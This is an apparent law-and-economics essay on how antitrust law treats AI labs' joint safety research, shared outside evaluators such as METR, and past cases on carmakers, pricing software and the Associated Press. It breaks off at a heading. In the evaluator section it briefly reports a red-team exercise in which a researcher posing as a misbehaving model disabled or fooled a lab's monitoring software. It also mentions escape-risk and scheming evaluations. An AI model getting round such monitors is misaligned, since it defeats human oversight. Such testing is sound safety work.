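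The bill does not appear to have become law. In late July 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed only the bill's introduction in the House and nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. That exemption does not appear to have become law either.

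WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) called substantive action unlikely in the near term because the House would be away from mid-September until after the midterm elections. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies shared the FTC chair's worry that an antitrust waiver could strengthen the largest labs. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

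### A launch month in a safety report

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, test each other's models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In January, A lets the group test an unreleased model. The joint report says the model finds far more software flaws than A's current one, and recommends another test "before the planned launch in April". B's head of safety forwards the report to B's product chief. B had also planned to launch in April, but delays its launch to June to avoid competing for attention.

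A plaintiff could prove that the labs agreed to share the report. Nothing so far shows that they agreed on launch dates, since B may have changed its date on its own. If A had replied that it would leave June to B, the exchange would look like an agreement to divide up launch dates, and the labs would have trouble avoiding the per se rule.

Without such a reply, a court would probably apply the rule of reason to the exchange itself. The plaintiff would have to show that B's delay harmed customers, for example by keeping a cheaper model off the market for two months. The labs could easily justify sharing the test results, but sharing the launch month would be much harder to justify. The testers could have asked A to arrange a second test before any release, without telling B and C when the release would be. If the labs had notified the project under the NCRPA, the limit on damages would probably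 not cover sharing the launch month, because the research did not need it.

B could also have reacted by launching in March. Customers would then get a new model sooner, so a plaintiff would struggle to show harm. But A would still have lost its advantage by agreeing to a safety test, and would be less likely to submit its next unreleased model. Such leaks can therefore weaken a safety project even when they increase competition.

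Under the Banks–Schiff bill, A would have a good claim to protection, because cyberattack tests address a listed risk and one date is a small part of a long technical report. The ban on exchanging price and cost information would not apply to a launch month. B would probably lose the exemption, because it used the report to plan a product and its controls did not stop the head of safety from forwarding the report. The plaintiff would still have to prove an ordinary antitrust violation.

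B's lawyers should lock the report as soon as they discover the mistake, preserve every copy as evidence and record who has read it. B should then take the product chief out of the launch decision and have people who have not seen the report decide again. It should tell A about the leak through lawyers, without discussing either company's dates. If B has a memo from December that recommended June for technical reasons, that memo would be its best evidence that the report did not cause the delay. The group should reissue the report without the launch month, although that will not help with anyone who remembers the month.

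## Whether joint research weakens competition on safety

A joint project can reduce competition even if the labs keep all their prices and launch dates secret from each other, because labs may also compete on safety. Antitrust law treats safety as part of a product's quality, and in *Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court assumed that competition improves it. People disagree about whether joint research makes models more or less safe.

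The case against pooling safety research is that it leaves all the participating labs with less safe models than if each had tried to beat the others. Some customers prefer safer models and can tell which ones are safer, so a lab gains sales by staying ahead of its rivals on safety. If it shares its safety research with those rivals, they catch up and its lead disappears. The lab then has less reason to pay for the research, and the same is true of its partners.

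One argument for pooling safety research is that labs fund too little of it on their own. The research is expensive, and competitors get much of the benefit without paying, because labs publish results and researchers change jobs. A lab that considers only its own gain therefore turns down projects that would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Labs that decide and pay together count each other's gains too, so they fund more of this work and their models become safer.

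Both arguments can be right about different research. The case against pooling is weak if customers don't notice or care about safety, but labs could also use a joint project to cut their research budgets, which would weaken the case for it.

### Do customers choose safer models?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety affects sales of frontier models, and nobody appears to have isolated the effect. Isolating it would be hard because many safety scores rise with general capability, so a company that buys the most capable model may get better safety scores without seeking them.

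Two episodes at OpenAI suggest that customers notice how a model behaves and don't always want the more cautious one. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after ChatGPT users complained that the model flattered them. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, many users missed the older model's warmer manner, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The users who complained may not have been typical.

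The labs evidently think safety is worth advertising. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, and in 2025 it and OpenAI each published the other's failures. But regulators, journalists and potential recruits also read these claims, so the claims don't show that safety wins customers. AI Central, summarising an analysis in Bloomberg Law, says the labs compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety, but it offers no evidence about what buyers choose.

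Customers have more reason to pay for safety when they would suffer from a model's failure. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that invents fewer facts or is harder to trick into revealing account details. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the bank bears almost none of that risk. Competition for customers is therefore more likely to make models reliable than to prevent catastrophes. Brookings warns of a "race to the bottom" without common standards, and wants a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. That proposal assumes that customers do not yet reward safety enough.

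### The carmakers and smog

The best-known American case about joint research and safety is about car exhaust. In the early 1950s, researchers identified cars as a major source of smog, and the public pressed carmakers to act. On 1 July 1955, the companies signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls.

According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's ruling in a later group of lawsuits, the companies also agreed to exchange all their technical data on the controls through a committee of their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. They also agreed not to publish development data or release finished devices to the public unless all of them consented. Each company could therefore keep its competitors from offering cleaner cars until it consented.

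The Justice Department took the matter to a grand jury, which sat for 18 months and was dismissed without returning an indictment. In January 1969 the department filed a civil case under Section 1 against the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused the companies of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

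TIME reported the allegations when the department sued. The department said the carmakers had agreed to wait a year longer than necessary to fit all cars with a device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. They fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The department also said that executives had lied when they called new exhaust controls "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models, and had given way only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government itself had encouraged.

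After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled the case before trial with a consent decree, which a court enforces as an order. Several states, counties and cities asked the court to reject the decree or require an admission of liability, because they wanted to claim treble damages. The law would have let them use a judgment against the carmakers after a trial as evidence, but not a consent decree. The carmakers refused to settle if they had to admit liability, and the court approved the decree without an admission in October 1969. The Supreme Court affirmed in March 1970.

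The decree in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a joint position to regulators, according to the summary published with Curtis (1981). It ended their cooperation without deciding whether they had agreed to delay anything.

The later lawsuits did not decide that either. States, cities and individuals asked the court to order the carmakers to fit pollution controls to older cars at the companies' expense. They said the companies had held back the crankcase device from at least the 1960 model year, but did not ask the court to rule on any specific delay. They also conceded that the carmakers had not conspired to stop outside manufacturers from making or selling controls. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed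 to delay installation, and still dismissed 34 cases. He thought the plaintiffs were trying to use antitrust law against a public nuisance. He also said the cross-licensing agreement was not in itself illegal.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1976 because the plaintiffs had conceded that the harm they wanted to remedy was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). By the same reasoning, if AI labs agreed to limit their work on safety, customers who received a worse model could claim a loss of competition, but people harmed by someone else's use of the model might have to rely on other laws.

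### How the court relaxed the decree

In August 1981, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to loosen the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the department had skipped the steps the law required, including explaining the change and inviting public comment. In November, Judge Curtis set the change aside for that reason and told the parties to start again.

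The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the old terms the following November. It expressly allowed the companies to do otherwise lawful joint research on pollution controls, but still barred them from agreeing to delay installing the controls or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install them. They could again file joint statements with regulators, but could not promise one another to withhold individual statements. They had to send the Justice Department any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about their research. These terms expired after five years.

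The settlement shows which terms the government found most dangerous, although it cannot prove that the carmakers conspired. The 1982 judgment let competitors share a laboratory while each decided for itself when to use the results. A safety venture between AI labs could use the same arrangement.

The history gives only limited support to the view that rivalry produces safety. Plaintiffs told Real that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy" on pollution controls after the decree. But Congress had also passed strict emission limits in 1970, so the decree may not have been the cause. Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust because everyone shared the same air. The carmakers may have worried less about losing customers than about a rival being first to prove to regulators that the controls worked. If so, a lab that shows a new safeguard is practical could put similar pressure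 on its competitors, even if no customer switches.

### When joint research increases effort

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a standard economic model of the choice between separate and joint research. Two identical companies first choose how much research to do, then compete by choosing how much to produce. Each company's research lowers its own cost of making each unit and, through knowledge leakage, its competitor's. Leakage is measured as the share of the research benefit that the competitor gets without paying. If leakage is 0.2, research that cuts a company's unit cost by $1 also cuts its competitor's by 20 cents.

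The result depends on how one company's research affects the other's sales. Suppose the highest price any customer would pay exceeds the initial unit cost by 10, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and an amount of research *x* costs *x*² (a research-cost parameter of 2). Writing β for leakage, the first company will produce

(10 + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂) / 3

where *x*₁ is its own research and *x*₂ is its competitor's. Its profit before paying for research is the square of that output. When β is below 0.5, the term 2β − 1 is negative, so research by the competitor costs the company sales. The competitor's lower costs hurt it more than the leaked knowledge helps. When β is above 0.5, the leaked knowledge is worth more and the company gains from its competitor's research.

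A company that decides alone adds research until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Since the two companies are identical, they choose the same amount, which satisfies

9*x* = (2 − β)(10 + (1 + β)*x*)

If they choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, each also counts its effect on the other. That adds 2β − 1 to the first bracket and turns it into 1 + β:

9*x* = (1 + β)(10 + (1 + β)*x*)

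With leakage of 0.2, the first equation gives *x* = 18/6.84 (about 2.63) and the second gives 12/7.56 (about 1.59). With leakage of 0.8, the first gives 12/6.84 (about 1.75) and the second gives 18/5.76 (about 3.13). The two equations are identical when leakage is 0.5. The table also shows the resulting output and profit.

| Leakage | Who decides on research | Research per company | Total output | Profit per company |
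|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each company alone | 2.63 | 8.77 | 12.31 |
| 0.2 | Both together | 1.59 | 7.94 | 13.23 |
| 0.8 | Each company alone | 1.75 | 8.77 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | Both together | 3.13 | 10.42 | 17.36 |

When little of each company's research leaks to the other, the companies do about 40% less research if they decide the amount together, because much of that research had only taken sales from the other company. When a lot leaks, they do nearly 80% more. They earn more by cooperating in both cases, so labs' desire to work together does not show that they will do more research.

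Customers do best when the companies cooperate only on research and keep competing on their products. With leakage at 0.8, coordinating output as well would raise research further, to 3.78 per company, but would reduce total output to 8.40, lower than with no cooperation.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction published under the same title, point out that cooperation can also change leakage itself, up to 1 when partners share everything through integrated laboratories. This matters a great deal for labs that plan to exchange findings. Suppose two companies start with leakage of 0.2 and do 2.63 each. If they begin to share everything but still set their budgets separately, the first equation gives only 1.43 each. Even after adding what each receives from the other, its unit cost falls by 2.86 instead of 3.16. If they share everything and also set their budgets together, the second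 equation gives 4.00 each.

On this model, two labs that agree to exchange all safety findings, but don't commit to funding the work, could both end up with less research than before. A jointly funded project would do better. Exchanging urgent warnings is less of a concern, since labs rarely do research to sell warnings.

### Why safety is different from lower costs

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their own analysis "very partial" and say that it ignores many crucial aspects of research. Later work extended the result to many other models of competition among a few firms, but some of the assumptions fit safety badly.

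A safer model raises a lab's profit only if customers value the safety or if it prevents accidents and lawsuits the lab would have to pay for, whereas lower costs raise profit even if no one notices them. A safer model may also be slower, refuse more requests or cost more to run. If safety did not raise the labs' profits, they would have no commercial reason to fund it, separately or together.

Safety also benefits people who never buy an AI model. In the economic model, even with lower costs, companies do less research than would be best for society, whether or not they cooperate. The shortfall is probably larger for safety research. Labs that decide together consider one another's gains, but they still have no commercial reason to consider the benefit to people who are spared a cyberattack on their hospital.

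However, a lab can benefit from a competitor's safety research even if it learns nothing from it, because a serious accident with one company's model could drive customers away from every lab or lead to new rules for the whole industry. Labs that decided together would consider this shared benefit, so joint decisions might increase safety research even when leakage was below 0.5.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety research leaks to rival labs. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to leak more than work on a specific product. A published method for detecting deception could help every lab, while a repair for one model's odd behaviour may be useless elsewhere. The case for joint funding is therefore stronger for general methods. But a joint venture can reduce its members' separate work, as seems to have happened at SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers.

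### Measurement, methods and ceilings

The terms of the labs' agreement also matter for safety because they determine what the labs can still do differently. The labs can share a way of measuring safety, share methods for improving it, or agree on how much safety to provide.

Shared measurement usually strengthens competition. If each lab tests its own models in its own way, customers can't compare the results, and a lab that has invested heavily in safety may look no better than one that hasn't. The carmakers did a good deal of joint work on measurement. An appendix to the 1982 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists reports on measuring nitric oxide and on cross-checking results between laboratories.

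Labs that share a common safety test may all work towards the same score and neglect what the test leaves out. They can reduce this risk by continuing to run their own tests and by letting outsiders publish competing benchmarks. A common test doesn't require labs to use the same safeguards, so it need not reduce the variety of approaches much.

**Shared methods** have a less predictable effect. Labs can still compete on how well and how soon they apply a method, but none gains a lasting lead from inventing it. Whether they invest more or less depends on leakage and on who sets the budget, as in the economic model.

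That model leaves out the value of trying different approaches, because it treats all research as adding to the same total. In practice, one approach may be wrong. Suppose two labs have each developed a test that misses one dangerous behaviour in ten, and that the gaps in the two tests are unrelated. A lab that ran both tests on its AI system would miss only one behaviour in a hundred. If the labs merged their research and kept a single test, both would miss one in ten, and they would miss the same ones. Real tests probably share some gaps, so the benefit of a second test would be smaller, but it would rarely be zero.

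Joint research does not have to end this variety. A venture can pay for two teams with different methods, and its members can continue their own research. Chrysler insisted on modifying engines instead of adding devices, despite the carmakers' joint programme. Real treated this as a sign that the companies cooperated poorly, but it also meant that the industry had more than one way to reduce pollution.

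The carmakers' exchange of methods also came to include product plans. According to the same appendix, in December 1968 American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented the emission controls for their 1970 cars to a joint panel. Labs could avoid this by sharing a method without saying which future model will use it.

**An agreed ceiling** limits how much safety each company provides, and it does the most harm because it removes the reward for doing better. The alleged delay of the crankcase device would have been such a ceiling. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

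Labs could create a ceiling on safety without naming a maximum. They might agree to introduce a safeguard on the same day, cap what each spends on safety, or give every partner a veto over new safeguards, as the carmakers did with their devices. None of these terms helps researchers discover anything, so the labs would struggle to defend them as ancillary to a joint project. A lab would also have little reason to try an unusual approach if it couldn't use the result until its competitors agreed.

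A minimum standard leaves each lab free to do better, but labs may treat it as a target if customers and regulators ask for nothing more, so Brookings wants rewards for companies that exceed it. Labs that adopt a common minimum could at least state in their agreement that each may add stronger safeguards at any time without telling the others first, and may advertise them.

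## Outside evaluators who work for several rival labs

A lab that does not want a rival near its unreleased models can bring in an outside evaluator. The evaluator sells no competing model, so a contract with it is not an agreement between rivals. But only a few organisations can do this work, and the same ones test models for most of the frontier labs. If an evaluator carries information or promises from one lab to another, the labs can end up with an agreement under Section 1 without speaking to each other.

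### What the evaluators see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had unusually wide access. For a report on the risk of AI agents escaping human control, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies also told METR how they used agents internally and monitored them, and disclosed some incidents they had not made public. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four.

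A later study by METR went deeper into one company's plans. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used data on training, computing power and unreleased results to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also learned when Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models.

Other evaluators have seen unreleased products from more than one rival. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, examined OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before release. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with both companies that gave it access to major new models before launch.

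### The embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

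The commitment does not depend on what other labs do, and Holland & Knight notes that it requires no coordination between competitors. Altman's public reply does not change that. Even if a court read the two statements as an agreement to let in inspectors, both companies would still be free to launch and price their models as they like.

Publication rights were harder to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets and evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

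On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish.

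The METR team has no access to Anthropic's customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. This restriction limits what evaluators can assess. In its earlier study of four companies, METR used architectural information to judge whether a model could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which affects whether monitoring can work at all.

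Amodei confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the embedded work had begun. METR's study of Anthropic's progress, published on 5 November, was a separate project. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan by 19 October, when Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

### When separate contracts become one conspiracy

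A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competitors made through a common partner. The partner is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the competitors' agreement with one another is the rim. A plaintiff who proves only the spokes has not proved a conspiracy among the competitors, though each dealing may still be unlawful on its own, usually under the rule of reason.

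In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing films after their first run for less than 25 cents or in double bills. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, although no direct evidence showed that they had discussed the plan with one another. Each distributor knew the others had received the demand, and each risked losing business if it complied alone but could profit if they all did. Their compliance also departed sharply from their earlier practice.

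The evidence in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) was more direct. The retailer was worried about low toy prices at warehouse clubs such as Costco, so it persuaded leading manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to limit what they sold to the clubs. The manufacturers did not want to give up a growing outlet while competitors kept selling there, so Toys "R" Us carried assurances from one to another and passed on complaints about any that did not comply. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the FTC that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves and that the retailer had organised the agreement.

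In *United States v. Apple* (2015), Apple's contracts with five large publishers helped create the rim, the agreement among the publishers themselves. Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which the publishers thought was too low. Before launching the iPad in 2010, Apple offered them contracts that let publishers set retail prices, subject to caps, but required them to match any lower price in another store. A publisher that let Amazon keep charging $9.99 would have had to match that price in Apple's store. Each publisher therefore had a strong reason to make Amazon let it set retail prices there too, but needed the others to press Amazon at the same time. Apple kept them informed about who else was signing. A divided Second Circuit held Apple liable for organising a price-fixing conspiracy, although Apple did not compete with the publishers.

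All three hubs were defendants and lost. An evaluator that organised a pact between labs could also be liable. Since a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any participant, a small non-profit could in principle owe three times the loss that several large companies had caused.

### The pricing software rulings

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the common partner was Cendyn, which licensed software that recommended room rates to hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests sued the hotels, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. The licences did not require the hotels to follow the recommendations, and the guests did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired through Cendyn, so the court decided only whether the licences themselves restrained trade. It did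 not decide what plaintiffs must show to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

The Third Circuit reached a different result on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a case about Atlantic City casino-hotels. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the court revived the lawsuit because the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels had fed confidential pricing data into shared software. The plaintiffs still have to prove that allegation. Mayer Brown also reports that a senior Justice Department official said in May that "software cannot launder collusion", signalling that the department might bring criminal cases.

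Mayer Brown reads both rulings as depending on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. That is a useful guide for evaluators, but Mayer Brown goes too far in saying that no antitrust theory holds if the software uses each client's data separately. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* pooled no data, but each accepted a plan that made sense only if the others accepted it too. Labs could do the same through an evaluator with perfect data security.

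### Four arrangements with a common evaluator

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each sign their own contract with METR, and METR shares nothing about either lab with the other. These facts are close to those in *Gibson*. Each lab has its own reason to sign, because outside testing finds flaws and reassures customers whether or not a rival also pays for it. Neither lab enters into an agreement with the other just by knowing that both use METR.

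A single contract could still cause trouble if a leading lab barred METR from working for any other developer, because that might leave the lab's rivals without a comparable evaluator. A much narrower measure, under discussion in October, would stop people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The labs could also add a rim, meaning an agreement among themselves, by deciding together what to demand from evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought similar control over publication, but each had its own secrets to protect, and there is no evidence that they coordinated. If they had agreed that neither would hire an evaluator without a veto over publication, evaluators could no longer have used one lab's terms to negotiate better ones with the other.

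A published comparison adds little risk, because customers see it at the same time as competitors and can use it to choose between products. Some details could still raise the risk. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report gave the months in which Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training. A competitor could use those months to estimate launch dates. If several labs agreed to reveal their training dates this way, a plaintiff could challenge the exchange, but one company's decision to let an evaluator publish its dates is not an agreement with its rivals.

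Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions made the report harder to check but kept the most useful technical information from competitors.

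Private reports are riskier. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree that METR will send each of them the other's results, the labs are exchanging information, even though a non-profit delivers it. As with a direct exchange, the legal risk depends mostly on the content. A lab that receives a warning that its rival's next model needs two more months of repairs learns that it can delay its own model without falling behind. If METR passed on the warning without the rival's knowledge, it would breach its contract, but the leak alone would not prove that the labs had agreed to anything. If METR added that the rival would wait until July provided the recipient did too, and the recipient then waited, the case would resemble *Toys "R" Us*.

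An evaluator may also reveal rivals' confidential results less obviously, by giving a lab only its own score but adding that it is the second best among unreleased models, or by using those results to set a pass mark. Mayer Brown describes software that mixes a client's own data with market-wide inputs as a grey area, and these practices belong there too. Test scores affect competition less directly than room rates do, so a plaintiff would have more trouble showing harm.

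In the "mutual auditor" version of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause, several developers hire the same auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. Each developer could sign a separate contract with the auditor and never meet the others.

Signing separate contracts with the auditor would probably not protect the labs. Suppose lab A's model fails and A stops work for three months. Lab B's model has passed, and B could expect to earn an extra $200 million in that time by winning customers from A, but its contract with the auditor requires it to stop too. B would accept such a clause only if it expected A to give up a similar chance when the positions were reversed. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court used the same reasoning to infer an agreement among competitors. The evidence of an agreement would be stronger here than it was in 1939, because each lab's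 contract would refer to the other labs' models.

B could answer that it has its own reason to stop, since a danger in A's model may also be present in B's. That would justify retesting B's model, and perhaps a short wait for the results, but not making B stay paused after its model had passed. The labs would then have to argue that the auditor's independence and objective tests take the pause outside the per se rule, an argument Felstead regards as open but uncertain.

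Each lab would face less antitrust risk if it promised only to stop when its own model fails. Some labs would make that promise whatever their rivals did, for the same reasons that they adopt internal safety rules. The auditor could publish the failure, and the other labs could each decide how to respond. This would protect safety less well, because a lab with a competing model might carry on, which Alaga and Schuett's scheme is meant to prevent.

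Choosing a government institute as the auditor would not by itself make the original version lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give the oil companies immunity.

### Keeping the contracts separate

Each lab should be able to sign, change or end its contract regardless of what the others do. A contract that takes effect only after three rivals have signed suggests that the labs are bargaining with one another. A clause that gives every lab the terms any other obtains suggests the same, because it links the contracts much as Apple's price-matching clause did. An evaluator may still want similar conditions from every lab. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions. If the evaluator writes such terms for its own reasons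 and offers them to each lab, their similarity is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The contract should also say that nobody may pass on another lab's results, plans or willingness to wait. METR already has detailed rules for this. Under its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it can see its answers. Staff may not confirm that they lack access to a model, since that would help an outsider work out which models they can access. The team embedded at Anthropic is separate from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

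Strict separation can make an evaluator less useful if it blocks urgent warnings about new attacks. The contracts could make an exception for warnings that leave out the affected lab's name, scores and schedule. With so few frontier labs, recipients may still guess which lab was affected, but that is a smaller problem than leaving the flaw unfixed.

If METR sent the full draft of a report comparing several labs' models to every lab for checking, each lab would see its rivals' confidential results and learn what those rivals later removed. METR could instead send each lab only the passages about its own models, then publish the complete report for everyone at once.

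### Independence and funding

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from labs for its work, but labs give it free access to models and computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves who stole one of METR's access keys in March used up $600,000 of credits that a developer had given it. The key worked only for public models, and METR does not believe the thieves reached sensitive information.

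Commercial evaluators may depend more heavily on labs. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. It is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Faculty may do good work, but it doesn't seem to fully meet Anthropic's standard for independence.

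Antitrust law does not require an evaluator to be independent, and independence is not a defence. A donor-funded evaluator that organised a pause could still be the hub of a conspiracy among the labs. Funding matters more as evidence of whether the labs agreed with one another. If each lab pays for its own tests, the payments are consistent with separate contracts. If the labs finance an evaluator together and their executives sit on its board, a court may treat the board's decisions as agreements among the labs, as the Supreme Court did with the football teams' jointly owned company in *American Needle*. The labs could then still defend joint funding as a way to pay for better tests, but they could no longer argue that they had no agreement with one another.

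Independence also makes the safety benefit more believable. Customers have less reason to trust a good score from an evaluator that would lose its access after giving a bad one, and a lab would have more trouble citing that score in court as a benefit.

### The FTC's demands of October 2026

In mid-October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, but its spokesperson confirmed that these demands concern potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC is asking about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, not about whether the labs have cooperated too closely.

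Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the demands are 50 pages long and also cover promotional materials. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other companies that it did not name. CBS News, citing Axios, reports that the FTC also planned to subpoena outside organisations. METR would be a natural source of evidence because it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it does not appear to have testified yet.

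An evaluator's private report can still matter in a consumer protection inquiry, because it may show whether a lab that advertised its models as safe knew otherwise. A confidentiality clause cannot override a valid FTC subpoena, and private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* could seek the same files if their case reaches discovery. An evaluator should therefore store each lab's records separately, so that it can answer a demand about one lab without revealing another's secrets. Its contracts should also require it to tell the affected lab about a demand, where the law allows, so that the lab can request confidential treatment before the evaluator hands over the files.

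## When a joint venture must admit other developers

A lab that cannot join its rivals' safety project may miss warnings and test results that members receive. Antitrust law gives it no general right to join. But if the members control something other developers need to compete, they run a serious legal risk by excluding a developer because it competes with them. The leading case comes from the newspaper business.

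### The Associated Press bylaws

In the early 1940s, more than 1,200 American newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative news agency. Each member sent in the routine news of its district and received everyone else's, along with reports from AP's own staff and from foreign agencies. AP's bylaws barred it from supplying non-members and barred members from giving their routine local news to anyone but AP. A non-member therefore could not get this news from AP or its members, which had about 83% of the country's English-language daily newspaper circulation.

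AP's board could admit a newspaper for free if it didn't compete with an existing member. If it did compete with a member and that member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members, give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and pay 10% of everything AP had collected since 1900 from members in the same field, such as morning papers in the same city. For a new morning paper in New York, this payment came to more than $1.4 million. Members in other cities had little reason to overrule an objection because, as Judge Learned Hand pointed out in the lower court, each might one day face an application from a competitor of its own.

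In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the bylaws were illegal on their face. AP had argued that newspapers could buy news from other agencies, and that some did well without AP. The Court answered that the bylaws could be illegal even if the members did not have a complete monopoly and AP's news was not indispensable. A newspaper without reports from AP, the largest agency, was probably at a disadvantage, and the members had combined to keep their competitors in that position.

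Justice Roberts, dissenting in part, thought the members were only keeping for themselves what they had produced at their own expense. He did not see why two newspapers could lawfully agree to exchange reports and share them with nobody else, but many newspapers could not. The majority accepted that a small exclusive deal might be reasonable, but rejected a scheme by most of the country's press to hamper its competitors. By the majority's reasoning, two labs that kept the results of a joint study to themselves would run less legal risk than six.

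The remedy was milder than the holding suggests. The January 1944 decree of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al*, left AP free to restrict admission. But members in the applicant's own city and field could no longer set or waive the conditions of admission, and the bylaws had to say that AP would not consider how admitting the applicant would affect competition with those members. The court suspended AP's ban on supplying outsiders only until AP changed its admission rules. Justice Douglas stressed in a concurrence that the decree did not require AP to serve every applicant. He left open what would happen if AP closed its membership to all newcomers.

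### When exclusion becomes illegal

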